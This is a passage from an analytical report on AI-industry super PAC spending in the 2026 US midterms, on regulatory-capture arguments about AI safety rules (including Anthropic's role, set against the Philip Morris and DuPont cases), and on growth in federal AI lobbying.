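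A further pro-industry group, Innovation Council Action, has pledged about $100 million, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future, which had appeared a few months earlier. It has a similar structure, in which a non-profit organisation, Public First Action, has ties to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First PAC for both. Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In the same announcement, Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone" after backing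 AI safeguards.

That promise addresses the weak point in the earlier example. If a defender can spend enough to cut the damage from an attack from 20 points to five, a lawmaker who expects to act alone has much less reason to hold back. But Public First could also use its money to oppose candidates who don't support safety rules, and a lawmaker with honest doubts about a safety bill could feel threatened by that.

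Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two equal gifts. When it announced the first in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that vast resources had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". The announcement put no limit on how Public First Action could use the money. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the gift as support for candidates. When it gave the second in July, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate.

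The restriction matters less than it may seem to, because money is interchangeable. If Anthropic pays for public education that Public First Action would have funded anyway, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the non-profit did fund election spending, sending nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter of 2026. A CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu notes that Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't trace where that money came from. But if the group would otherwise have done little public education, the restriction did keep Anthropic's money from adding to its election spending.

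People at Anthropic have also given money without that restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). In April 2026, the company also set up a conventional political action committee, to which employees can each give up to $5,000 a year to fund donations to candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

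Companies, executives and investors with a stake in AI had given more than $180 million to political groups on both sides by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, objects to both networks because, it says, a tiny group of donors is crowding out everyone else. That objection applies to Public First even if the laws it favors would benefit the public.

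### The New York primary

The two networks fought their largest battle over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win the seat. A month later Leading the Future pledged to stop him. It said it would also aggressively oppose other politicians who took similar positions, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

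Micah Lasher, another assemblyman in the race, had co-sponsored the same act, but Leading the Future did not oppose him. This makes more sense as an attempt to deter others than as an attempt to keep supporters of the law out of Congress, because Bores was much more closely identified with AI safety and his defeat would be more noticeable. White told KERA News that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the networks mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

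One early advertisement against Bores did mention the issue, warning that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Public First and others responded with advertisements supporting him.

On 23 June 2026 Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote and Bores came second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he also promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

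Published spending totals for the race range from about $21 million to more than $29 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election filings for The Intercept, gives the lowest total. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives separate figures for each network.

| Source | Groups counted | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
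|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First | Not separated | Not separated | $21.3 million |
| Stan | Leading the Future and Public First | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | About $23 million |
| KERA News | Groups tied to OpenAI or Anthropic | Not separated | Not separated | Over $23 million |
| Politico | Leading the Future and all the super PACs supporting Bores | Over $18 million | $8 million | Over $26 million |
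| Rogelberg | Leading the Future and all the super PACs supporting Bores | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |
| KERA News | All AI and technology groups | Not separated | Not separated | Over $29 million |

Every source that separates the two sides' spending reports that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores and that his supporters spent nearly twice that or more. The sources differ mainly in which of his supporters they count. Totals for the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, range from $21 million to $23 million, probably because of later filings or different views of which committees belong to Public First. The higher totals add independent groups, such as a super PAC that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen created, which spent $3.3 million for Bores.

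Leading the Future probably did not cause the defeat. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead in March, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

Leading the Future didn't celebrate, and its election-night statement didn't mention Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" but that politicians didn't seem to fear it much afterward. Carson called the result a tactical defeat but a strategic victory. Adam Kovacevich, head of the trade association Chamber of Progress, replied that people only need to spin a result when they have lost. All three had a stake in how other politicians saw the race. The best evidence for Calvin's view is that Leading the Future seems to have changed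 tactics. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

### The November results

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, by White's count on election day. About $50 million of this helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. Crypto groups spent more than twice as much.

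Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race in November was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

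Both networks had been much more active in the primaries, where they spent a combined $50.7 million. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The South Carolina money alone is 6 per cent of White's total, so Sledge must have missed some late spending or counted that race as safe. Either way, the share was small. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan.

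Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups held back because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another possible explanation for some of this restraint is that money given to a candidate who is certain to win still earns their goodwill, and a primary in a safe seat can decide who holds the seat for decades. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

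### Why wins and losses are a poor measure

Committees can raise their success rates by backing candidates who would have won anyway. A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the group's candidates had won 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92 per cent. White sorted the races by how close they were expected to be and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56 per cent). Of all the contests the crypto and AI groups entered, 61 per cent were safe for their side, but these received only 18 per cent of the groups' spending.

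The losses can also mislead. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported the day after the election that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of that money came from the crypto industry, and Republicans did badly that year. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from them. Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Stan reports that most Republicans supported by either AI network lost in the closest races. If Republicans on both sides of the AI debate lost, their party probably mattered more than their views on AI.

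Anger about data centres makes the results even harder to interpret. Data centres can raise electricity prices and use a lot of water, and on election day voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits the issue with helping to shape key races. Andrews's nickname for Graham was about data centres. A South Carolinian who voted against Graham because of data centres may have no opinion on whether developers should test their models for dangerous abilities.

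Even a fair count of wins would not measure deterrence. A super PAC could lose every race and still deter 30 legislators from introducing AI bills. It could also win every race without stopping other legislators from introducing them. Lawmakers don't announce that they dropped a bill out of fear, and few would admit it if asked. Those who appear in news reports about defying the industry are the ones it failed to deter.

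Capture is also hard to prove when election spending deters lawmakers from introducing a bill. Leading the Future's intent is unusually clear, because it publicly threatened politicians who supported strict rules. But Carpenter and Moss also require evidence of harm and influence, and a bill that nobody introduced leaves very little evidence of either.

### What would measure deterrence

A better test would compare what lawmakers did before and after the threat. It could take everyone who sponsored or voted on AI safety bills in the year before August 2025 and check whether they still did so after Leading the Future launched, after it named Bores as a target, and after Bores lost.

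A simple comparison over time would be misleading, because in the same period Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House became interested in regulating frontier models, and the public became more hostile to AI. A researcher could allow for these changes by comparing lawmakers who had more to fear from the threat with those who had less, such as those who were retiring. Suppose that the share of state legislators sponsoring an AI safety bill fell from 30 to 24 per cent among those seeking re-election, but rose from 30 to 34 per cent among those retiring. If sponsorship would have risen by four percentage points in both groups without the threat, the estimated effect of the threat is a fall of ten points, although the raw fall was six.

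Retiring legislators may differ from other legislators in ways that affect their interest in AI, so it would help to also compare state legislators who plan to run for Congress with those who don't. Those who plan to run should be the most cautious, because the largest attacks have been in congressional races. The researcher would also have to read the bills, because a frightened legislator may still sponsor one but remove the ban on releasing dangerous models, and a count of sponsors would miss that. Counting votes would also miss some of the effect, since leaders rarely schedule a vote on a bill their members are afraid of.

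Public First, a rival network, complicates any such study because it appeared only months after Leading the Future. If sponsorship didn't fall, the threat might have been weak from the start, or it might have been strong until Public First offered lawmakers protection. Campaigners would need to keep raising money only in the second case.

The public record gives little sign of widespread fear. States continued to pass AI laws through 2026, and Lori Trahan proposed stronger federal rules after the primary. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* points to Lasher and to Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican. The White House had opposed Fiefia's AI bill, and he made AI super PACs' money a theme of his successful campaign. These examples suggest that the spending did not silence lawmakers in general, but they provide little evidence about whether there would have been many more bills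 without it.

The crypto industry's earlier success may not carry over to AI. Few voters had strong views on crypto regulation in 2024, so a lawmaker who gave way to the industry lost almost nothing. Carson told NOTUS that AI is different because everyone has a view on it, and a lawmaker who gives way to AI companies may now have to explain that to voters.

### Whether the attacks helped the safety side

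Some safety advocates think Leading the Future helped their cause. Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. KERA News likewise concluded that the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile. Carson said he would welcome another such fight because this one had made AI safety more prominent.

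The timing only partly supports Calvin's account. In March, four months after Leading the Future had named Bores as its target, a poll for a rival campaign still had him at 11 per cent. Most of his rise came later, when his supporters were also spending heavily. Between $12 million and $15 million from Public First would have helped an obscure candidate even without a backlash. But Public First might not have spent so much on Bores if Leading the Future hadn't attacked him, so the attack probably helped him indirectly.

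The industry's spending almost certainly helped Public First raise money. The organisation took in $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary, and its organisers attributed this to anger at the spending. None of that money came from Anthropic, whose second gift was announced three weeks later.

There is less evidence that the spending changed what the wider public cared about. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Most voters outside Manhattan saw advertisements that didn't mention AI, so the advertisements are unlikely to have made them think about it more.

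Candidates talked about technology companies far more than before. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about holding the industry to account in 136 races for Congress or governor. The group campaigns against large technology companies and searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", so its count is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. The super PACs contributed to the corruption theme, and one advertisement in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having their support.

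Voters who dislike AI companies may be easier to win over to safety rules, but they may also want other policies, such as a pause on building data centres. Lasher supports a pause, but Bores did not. A pause would not require any developer to test a model or report an incident, but it could cost the industry far more than the RAISE Act. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote after the primary that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

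## When safety rules serve established companies

Some companies respond to a safety campaign by joining it. Their managers may agree with the campaigners, or they may have concluded that a new rule would hurt their competitors more than it hurts them. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because a company with either motive will support the same bill. Several investors and officials say that leading AI developers are using fear of AI to win rules that shield them from competition, and that safety advocates are helping them, knowingly or not. These critics are alleging entrenching capture, and whether the charge holds depends on what the rules say and whom they cover.

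### How a compliance cost can protect a large company

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is about the same for every company. Even a company with few customers has to read the law, write the safety plan, keep the records and deal with the regulator. Suppose this costs $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share if companies under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
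| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $100 million | 5% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without an exemption, the largest company would hardly notice the cost and the smallest would probably close.

A large company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money. Suppose that without the rule, a small competitor would grow and take 1 per cent of the $10 billion company's sales, or $100 million a year. If the large company makes a 20 per cent profit on those sales, it would lose $20 million a year. If the rule keeps the competitor out, it costs the large company $5 million and saves it $20 million, even if it makes nobody safer.

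With the exemption, the large company pays its $5 million and still faces the competitor, so it has no such commercial reason to want the rule. The exemption creates a smaller problem, because a company that grows past $500 million owes the full $5 million. At a 20 per cent profit margin, it needs another $25 million in sales to make up for that. A few companies might therefore stay small or sell themselves to a larger one.

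Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a model-based threshold set at today's frontier will eventually catch smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If the price of computing power halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $6 million in eight years but still exceed the same limit on the number of operations. Ball would rather regulate companies than models. SB 53 partly does this, since most of its duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as the size of its models.

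Regulation is also just one of many barriers to entry. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve all customers more cheaply than several could. Training a model is very expensive but running it is cheap, so the average cost falls as more people use it. Talent, data and computing power are also scarce. A $5 million compliance bill would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

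Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition behind the frontier, where models are cheaper to train. A fixed compliance cost would therefore mainly hurt companies there, which frontier safety laws mostly do not cover.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory explained why an industry might want regulation, but not how it could ask for it without embarrassment. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offered an answer in 1983 that he called "Bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from laws in the American South that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut legal competitors for one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and they could do so without ever meeting the bootleggers.

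Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, observes that people often look to regulation for protection, citing London's weavers, who got a clause about cloth into Magna Carta in the thirteenth century. The theory is most useful for explaining the form a rule takes. Baptists would have been happy with a law that also punished illegal sellers severely, but it would have ruined the bootleggers.

In a later example, the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act led to a requirement that new coal-fired power stations remove a set share of the sulphur from their smoke. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States wanted every new power station to install the same expensive equipment, even those burning low-sulphur western coal, because western coal would then lose much of its advantage. A simple limit on emissions could have achieved similar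 results for less money.

Almost every rule benefits some company, so a determined critic can find a bootlegger behind almost any campaign. Yandle, who invented the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, calls it "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* and notes that scholars have used it to explain subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Finding a company that profits from a rule is a reason to read the rule closely, but the people who campaigned for it may still be right about the danger.

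### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over cigarettes. Health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids spent the next nine years asking Congress to give the agency that authority. Philip Morris, which made Marlboro and sold about half of all American cigarettes, supported them. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The Senate passed the bill 79 to 17, and it became law in June 2009.

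Critics had some reason to say the law favoured Philip Morris, the market leader. It restricted advertising, which matters most to a brand that is trying to take customers from the leader. Cigarettes on sale in early 2007 could stay on the market, but new ones needed the FDA's permission or had to be substantially equivalent to old ones. The law banned fruit and sweet flavours, which few smokers bought, but allowed menthol, which millions smoked. It also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes altogether. Reynolds and Lorillard later sued to overturn the marketing restrictions, and Philip Morris did not join them.

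Philip Morris probably had motives besides protection from competitors. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's internal documents and concluded in 2005 that it hoped government regulation would repair its reputation, which was hurting it with investors, politicians and juries.

The health groups knew who their ally was and still thought the law was worth having. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21 per cent in 2009 to under 12 per cent in 2022, but taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes also contributed, so nobody can credit the law with much of the decline. The FDA did not propose banning menthol cigarettes until 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in early 2025.

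The law's effect on competition is easiest to see in e-cigarettes, which the FDA brought under the law in 2016. Makers had to apply for permission to sell each product and submit scientific studies that could cost millions of dollars. The FDA turned away applications for millions of products, mostly from small companies. The first e-cigarette it authorised, in 2021, came from R.J. Reynolds, which had fought the law but gained from it because it was large enough to comply.

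This law is a good candidate for the weak capture that Carpenter and Moss describe. It probably does some good, but it does less than it could have, and it protects established companies.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the theory but promised in advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1980 DuPont helped found an industry group to oppose further restrictions.

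In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont backed international limits, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production roughly in half by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont told three US senators that the evidence did not yet justify ending CFC production. Later that month, a scientific panel convened by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

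DuPont had commercial reasons to change sides. CFCs were an old product with many makers and thin profits, and brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. The substitutes needed research and new factories that few competitors could match, and they would sell at higher prices, which nobody would pay while CFCs were legal. An American ban alone would have left foreign companies selling the cheaper product, so DuPont was better off with a treaty.

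But these commercial advantages do not explain the timing very well, because the evidence changed in March 1988 while the market stayed the same. DuPont's own scientists took the panel's findings seriously, and the company may also have feared lawsuits. It seems likely that the evidence persuaded DuPont that CFCs had no future, and that its lead in substitutes made this much easier to accept.

Governments soon strengthened the treaty into a near-total ban on CFCs, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases and needed their own limits. Despite this problem and DuPont's profit, the treaty was not a case of capture, because policy moved towards the public interest.

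The ozone treaty took DuPont's harmful product off the market, while the tobacco law left Marlboro on sale. In later cases, a company that supports a rule against its own dangerous conduct deserves more trust than one that supports a rule mainly restricting other companies.

### The charge against AI safety advocates

Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's theory to AI in a section of a June 2023 essay called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen (2023)). According to SiliconANGLE (2023), his Baptists are people spreading a moral panic about AI, and his bootleggers are those who take advantage of it. Andreessen said the bootleggers were the heads of AI companies, who would profit if the government protected them from startups and open-source models.

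In October 2025, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a more careful version of the charge. It says many safety advocates are undoubtedly sincere, and that it would be unfair to accuse them of seeking capture. Its argument is that they help incumbents anyway, because public concern about AI makes it easier for large companies to ask for rules that suit them. The argument has four steps:

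1. Safety advocates make voters and lawmakers afraid of AI.
2. Fear leads lawmakers to pass rules they would not otherwise have passed.
3. The largest AI companies shape those rules, because they have the expertise and the lobbyists.
4. The rules burden smaller competitors and developers of open models more than they burden the largest companies.

If all four are true, safety advocates strengthen the companies they want to restrain.

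### Whether fear produces the rules

R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25 per cent rated its benefits as high. Safety advocates have contributed to this concern, but R Street lists unemployment among the most prominent fears, and most safety groups campaign mainly on other issues.

People may also have become afraid without any campaign. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a recurring cycle in which a new technology inspires wonder, then fear, then legislation, with examples from the printing press to lifts and comic books. Dickinson thinks the resulting laws tend to entrench incumbents, and would rather let courts apply general rules on fraud, negligence and contracts. But if the cycle is that old, it is hard to blame today's safety advocates for starting it.

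Frightened lawmakers also propose rules that no established company would write. R Street's own examples include a bill that would let the government seize the assets of companies it believes are developing superintelligence, and a nationwide pause on building data centres. Asset seizure would be a disaster for the leading developers. A pause could protect companies that already have plenty of computing power, but it would also delay the leading developers' plans to build more, which are the most ambitious.

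Critics who say that safety rules serve established companies usually compare rules inspired by safety advocates with no rules at all. Some defenders of these campaigns reject that comparison because they think governments will regulate AI anyway. They argue that if safety advocates stayed away, officials would still hear from companies, unions and professions pursuing their own interests, but would hear less about catastrophic risk. Others answer that advocates can't control what frightened lawmakers do, so a campaign for a narrow safety test may help to pass a much broader and worse law. Both arguments are plausible, though the second applies less to a campaign that names the exact rule it wants.

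R Street says its warning holds whatever the size of the risks. That is right about whether companies have an opportunity, but capture also requires harm to the public. Suppose a rule reduces competition and costs customers $1 billion a year, but prevents expected losses of $5 billion a year. The public is $4 billion a year better off, even if the largest developers also gain. If the risk is imaginary, the public loses $1 billion a year. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about whether the same rule is capture, even if they agree about who profits.

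### Whether the largest companies want the rules

A 2025 paper by Metcalf, which Longterm Wiki's *AI safety and regulatory capture* summarises, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few companies hold most of the power. Metcalf also finds that existing proposals for preventing capture are inadequate. Ball adds that capture doesn't require corruption, since regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know far more than they do.

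These are good reasons to design rules carefully. They show that companies could use safety rules against competitors, but not that any have tried.

The best evidence that established companies have tried to shape safety rules in their favour comes from May 2023. Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models, and Microsoft also endorsed licensing that month. Licensing is a barrier to entry, since nobody can compete without a licence. Altman said the rules should not hold back small companies and open-source developers. But OpenAI was then the market leader, and a licensing agency would probably have relied heavily on its advice.

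By May 2025 Altman had changed position, and told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". This weakens the theory that OpenAI wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors. R Street describes a market in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a strong open model only months before Altman's 2025 testimony. A licensing barrier would therefore have been more valuable to OpenAI in 2025 than in 2023, yet it no longer wanted one. Perhaps it had never expected a strict law, or it decided that a licence would slow it down more than its rivals.

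Ball writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". The paper gives little evidence for this, and a footnote adds that large technology firms have often used existing regulation to their advantage instead. One exception came in 2021, when Facebook proposed that websites should keep their legal protection for what users post only if they had systems for removing unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems, but many smaller sites did not. Still, Ball's claim fits AI developers since 2024 well.

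Most of the largest developers opposed SB 1047, and technology trade associations fought even the weaker SB 53. Executives who expected these rules to protect their companies would not have worked so hard to stop them. Some developers may still see safety rules as a way to protect their position, but that charge poorly describes the industry as a whole.

Ball is more worried about established interests outside the AI industry. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lose business to AI, and together they far outnumber AI developers. A central AI regulator would give them one place to ask for protection. They might, for example, ask it to require a licensed human to review any AI output that competes with a licensed profession's work. Such a rule might be sensible for some medical decisions, but it would also protect professional fees. Safety advocates who want a powerful regulator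 should take this danger seriously, even if no AI company ever captures the regulator.

### Whether competitors and open models lose

Critics had better grounds for this part of the charge in early 2024 than they do now, because the shutdown requirement in the first versions of SB 1047 favoured companies that keep their models on their own servers. Legislators later narrowed that requirement.

The laws that passed put a much lighter burden on small companies. The revenue thresholds in California and New York even give a well-funded startup with little revenue a small advantage over an established company with an equally powerful model.

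Smaller companies can still lose out. If a developer passes its compliance costs on to customers, startups that build products on its models pay more. Legislators could also lower the thresholds later, once a regulator and its paperwork exist. Ball's warning applies to any law that sets its threshold by computing power alone. Campaigners can address the last two problems by writing the revenue threshold into the statute and adjusting it for inflation.

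The same debate took place in November 2023, during the first international AI safety summit, in Britain. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* responded to claims that government action would benefit only the largest companies. It argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and that some of the leading companies' challengers also wanted government to intervene. A challenger's support is better evidence for a rule than an incumbent's, because barriers to entry threaten challengers more.

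### Using safety to avoid rules

Critics on the other side of the debate accuse AI companies of using safety to avoid regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) starts from the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between companies using technology to avoid an existing law and trying to change what the law will be.

Their examples of avoidance mostly concern data. Federated learning, for instance, trains a model on many people's devices without collecting the data in one place, which can protect privacy. But in 2021 Google told EU officials that such techniques should take priority and would make it difficult to give regulators the direct access to data sets that a draft of the AI Act required.

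Safety testing is the most relevant example of changing the law. Several developers have promised to add matching safeguards if tests show that a model has reached some dangerous ability. Yew and Judge notice that companies present these tests as rigorous science when explaining their own policies, but say the science is too new to write into law when discussing legislation. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic called the newness of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had made a similar argument a year before. Companies also fund outside research on testing, which makes their voluntary policies look more credible.

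The two descriptions are less contradictory than they seem, because a test may be good enough to show that one model can help with a cyberattack but not good enough to prove that another can't. A company could reasonably act on the first result and still oppose a law that depends on the second. Yew and Judge do not say the techniques are ineffective. Their evidence is mainly about how companies describe the techniques, and it does not show that lawmakers would otherwise have passed stricter rules. Their clearest case is open-source software. Google asked the EU to leave it outside the AI Act, and the final law contains a broad exemption, but many small developers wanted the same thing.

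If Yew and Judge are right, safety work leads mainly to capture that weakens regulation, the opposite of what Sacks and Andreessen describe. The two accusations often involve the same company. Sacks says Anthropic causes too much regulation, while Yew and Judge quote it asking for less. One strategy could fit both descriptions, because a developer may prefer a light law that copies its own practices over a strict law or no law. Campaigners would then have a harder time asking for more once the light law passed.

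### Private regulators

R Street proposes private governance as a remedy for capture, with insurers, standards bodies and other organisations competing to set rules for AI. It cites credit-rating agencies as private companies that provide trustworthy assessments, but Yew and Judge cite them as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the banks' own bonds, which gave the agencies good reason to be generous. Competition between private regulators can make this worse if developers choose which one to pay, because the most lenient regulator may win the most business.

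Ball proposes a version with more government involvement. The government would license several private bodies to certify frontier developers, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. Joining would be voluntary. The proposal includes safeguards against the private bodies competing to be lenient, but the fixed-cost problem remains. If certification costs $5 million a year, a large developer can easily afford the protection and a small one cannot. A private system can also entrench incumbents, unless small companies can get certified cheaply.

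### Anthropic's motives

Anthropic is the best test of the charge that safety rules serve established companies, because it has supported safety legislation more consistently than any other large developer. It cautiously supported the amended SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws, and has helped fund Public First Action.

Anthropic has clear commercial reasons to do so. It sells itself as the careful AI company, and that reputation is worth more if customers and governments think AI is dangerous. Warnings about what its models might do also advertise how capable they are. And Anthropic already pays for safety work that a law might force on others. If it voluntarily spent $100 million a year on testing that a rival skipped, a law requiring both companies to do the tests would cost the rival $100 million a year and Anthropic nothing extra. This would help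 Anthropic against other large developers, but it wouldn't keep out startups that the law exempts.

Sacks made the accusation in reply to an essay by Jack Clark. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, reports that Clark had described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei then published a longer statement, which Fortune (2025) describes as a rebuttal of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies. He pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and said harming startups would make no sense because so many are Anthropic's customers.

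The argument about customers applies only to startups that build products on Anthropic's models. Startups that train their own models are its competitors, and a company could want more customers and fewer competitors. The exemption is a better answer because it covers both kinds of startup.

Outside opinions are not much help here, because these commentators have financial interests too. Fortune reports that the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but Hoffman's firm has invested in it. Sacks and Andreessen made their careers investing in startups, so they have a similar interest on the other side. Andreessen Horowitz also funds Leading the Future, so anyone who sees capture in Anthropic's support for legislation should see the same danger in that spending.

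By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Anthropic clearly intended to influence the law, and it probably did influence SB 53, because the law contains most of what the company had asked for a year earlier. The charge of entrenching capture fails the test of harm, because SB 53 gives Anthropic almost no protection from smaller competitors. The charge of weakening capture is stronger, because several of the changes Anthropic requested in 2024 made California's rules lighter. But many people with no stake in Anthropic also preferred the lighter approach, and the company's proposed liability for catastrophes would have applied to its own models.

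Export controls are a better example of a rule that would help Anthropic against competitors. Amodei has argued for tighter limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, which would slow Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and cost Anthropic very little. There is good reason to think Anthropic's belief in these limits is sincere, because many national security officials with nothing to gain support them too, and Anthropic has given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Still, export controls are the policy on which Anthropic's beliefs and commercial interests agree most closely.

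## Whether safety campaigns provoke the lobby, and which choices lower the risk

The number of people lobbying the US federal government on AI rose by 168 per cent between 2022 and 2025. AI safety campaigns grew over the same years, but this does not show that they caused the rise. Companies had many other reasons to hire lobbyists, and much of the growth came from industries that no frontier safety bill would affect.

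### AI lobbying from 2022 to 2026

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) give the best yearly figures in *Generative Influence*. They work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules for AI. They searched the disclosures that lobbyists file with the House of Representatives for mentions of AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres, and counted everyone who reported such work at least once in a year. The table lists their counts alongside some events that could explain them.

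| Year | Federal lobbyists working on AI | Safety campaigns | Other reasons to lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | Little public campaigning | US limits on chip exports to China; ChatGPT appears in November |
| 2023 | 2,210 | Open letter for a pause; statement on extinction risk; President Biden's AI order | Copyright suits; negotiations on the EU's AI Act |
| 2024 | 3,101 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 and Newsom vetoes it | EU adopts the AI Act; states consider hundreds of other AI bills |
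| 2025 | 3,570 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act; opposition to the federal moratorium | Data centres; chip sales to China; lawsuits over chatbots and children |
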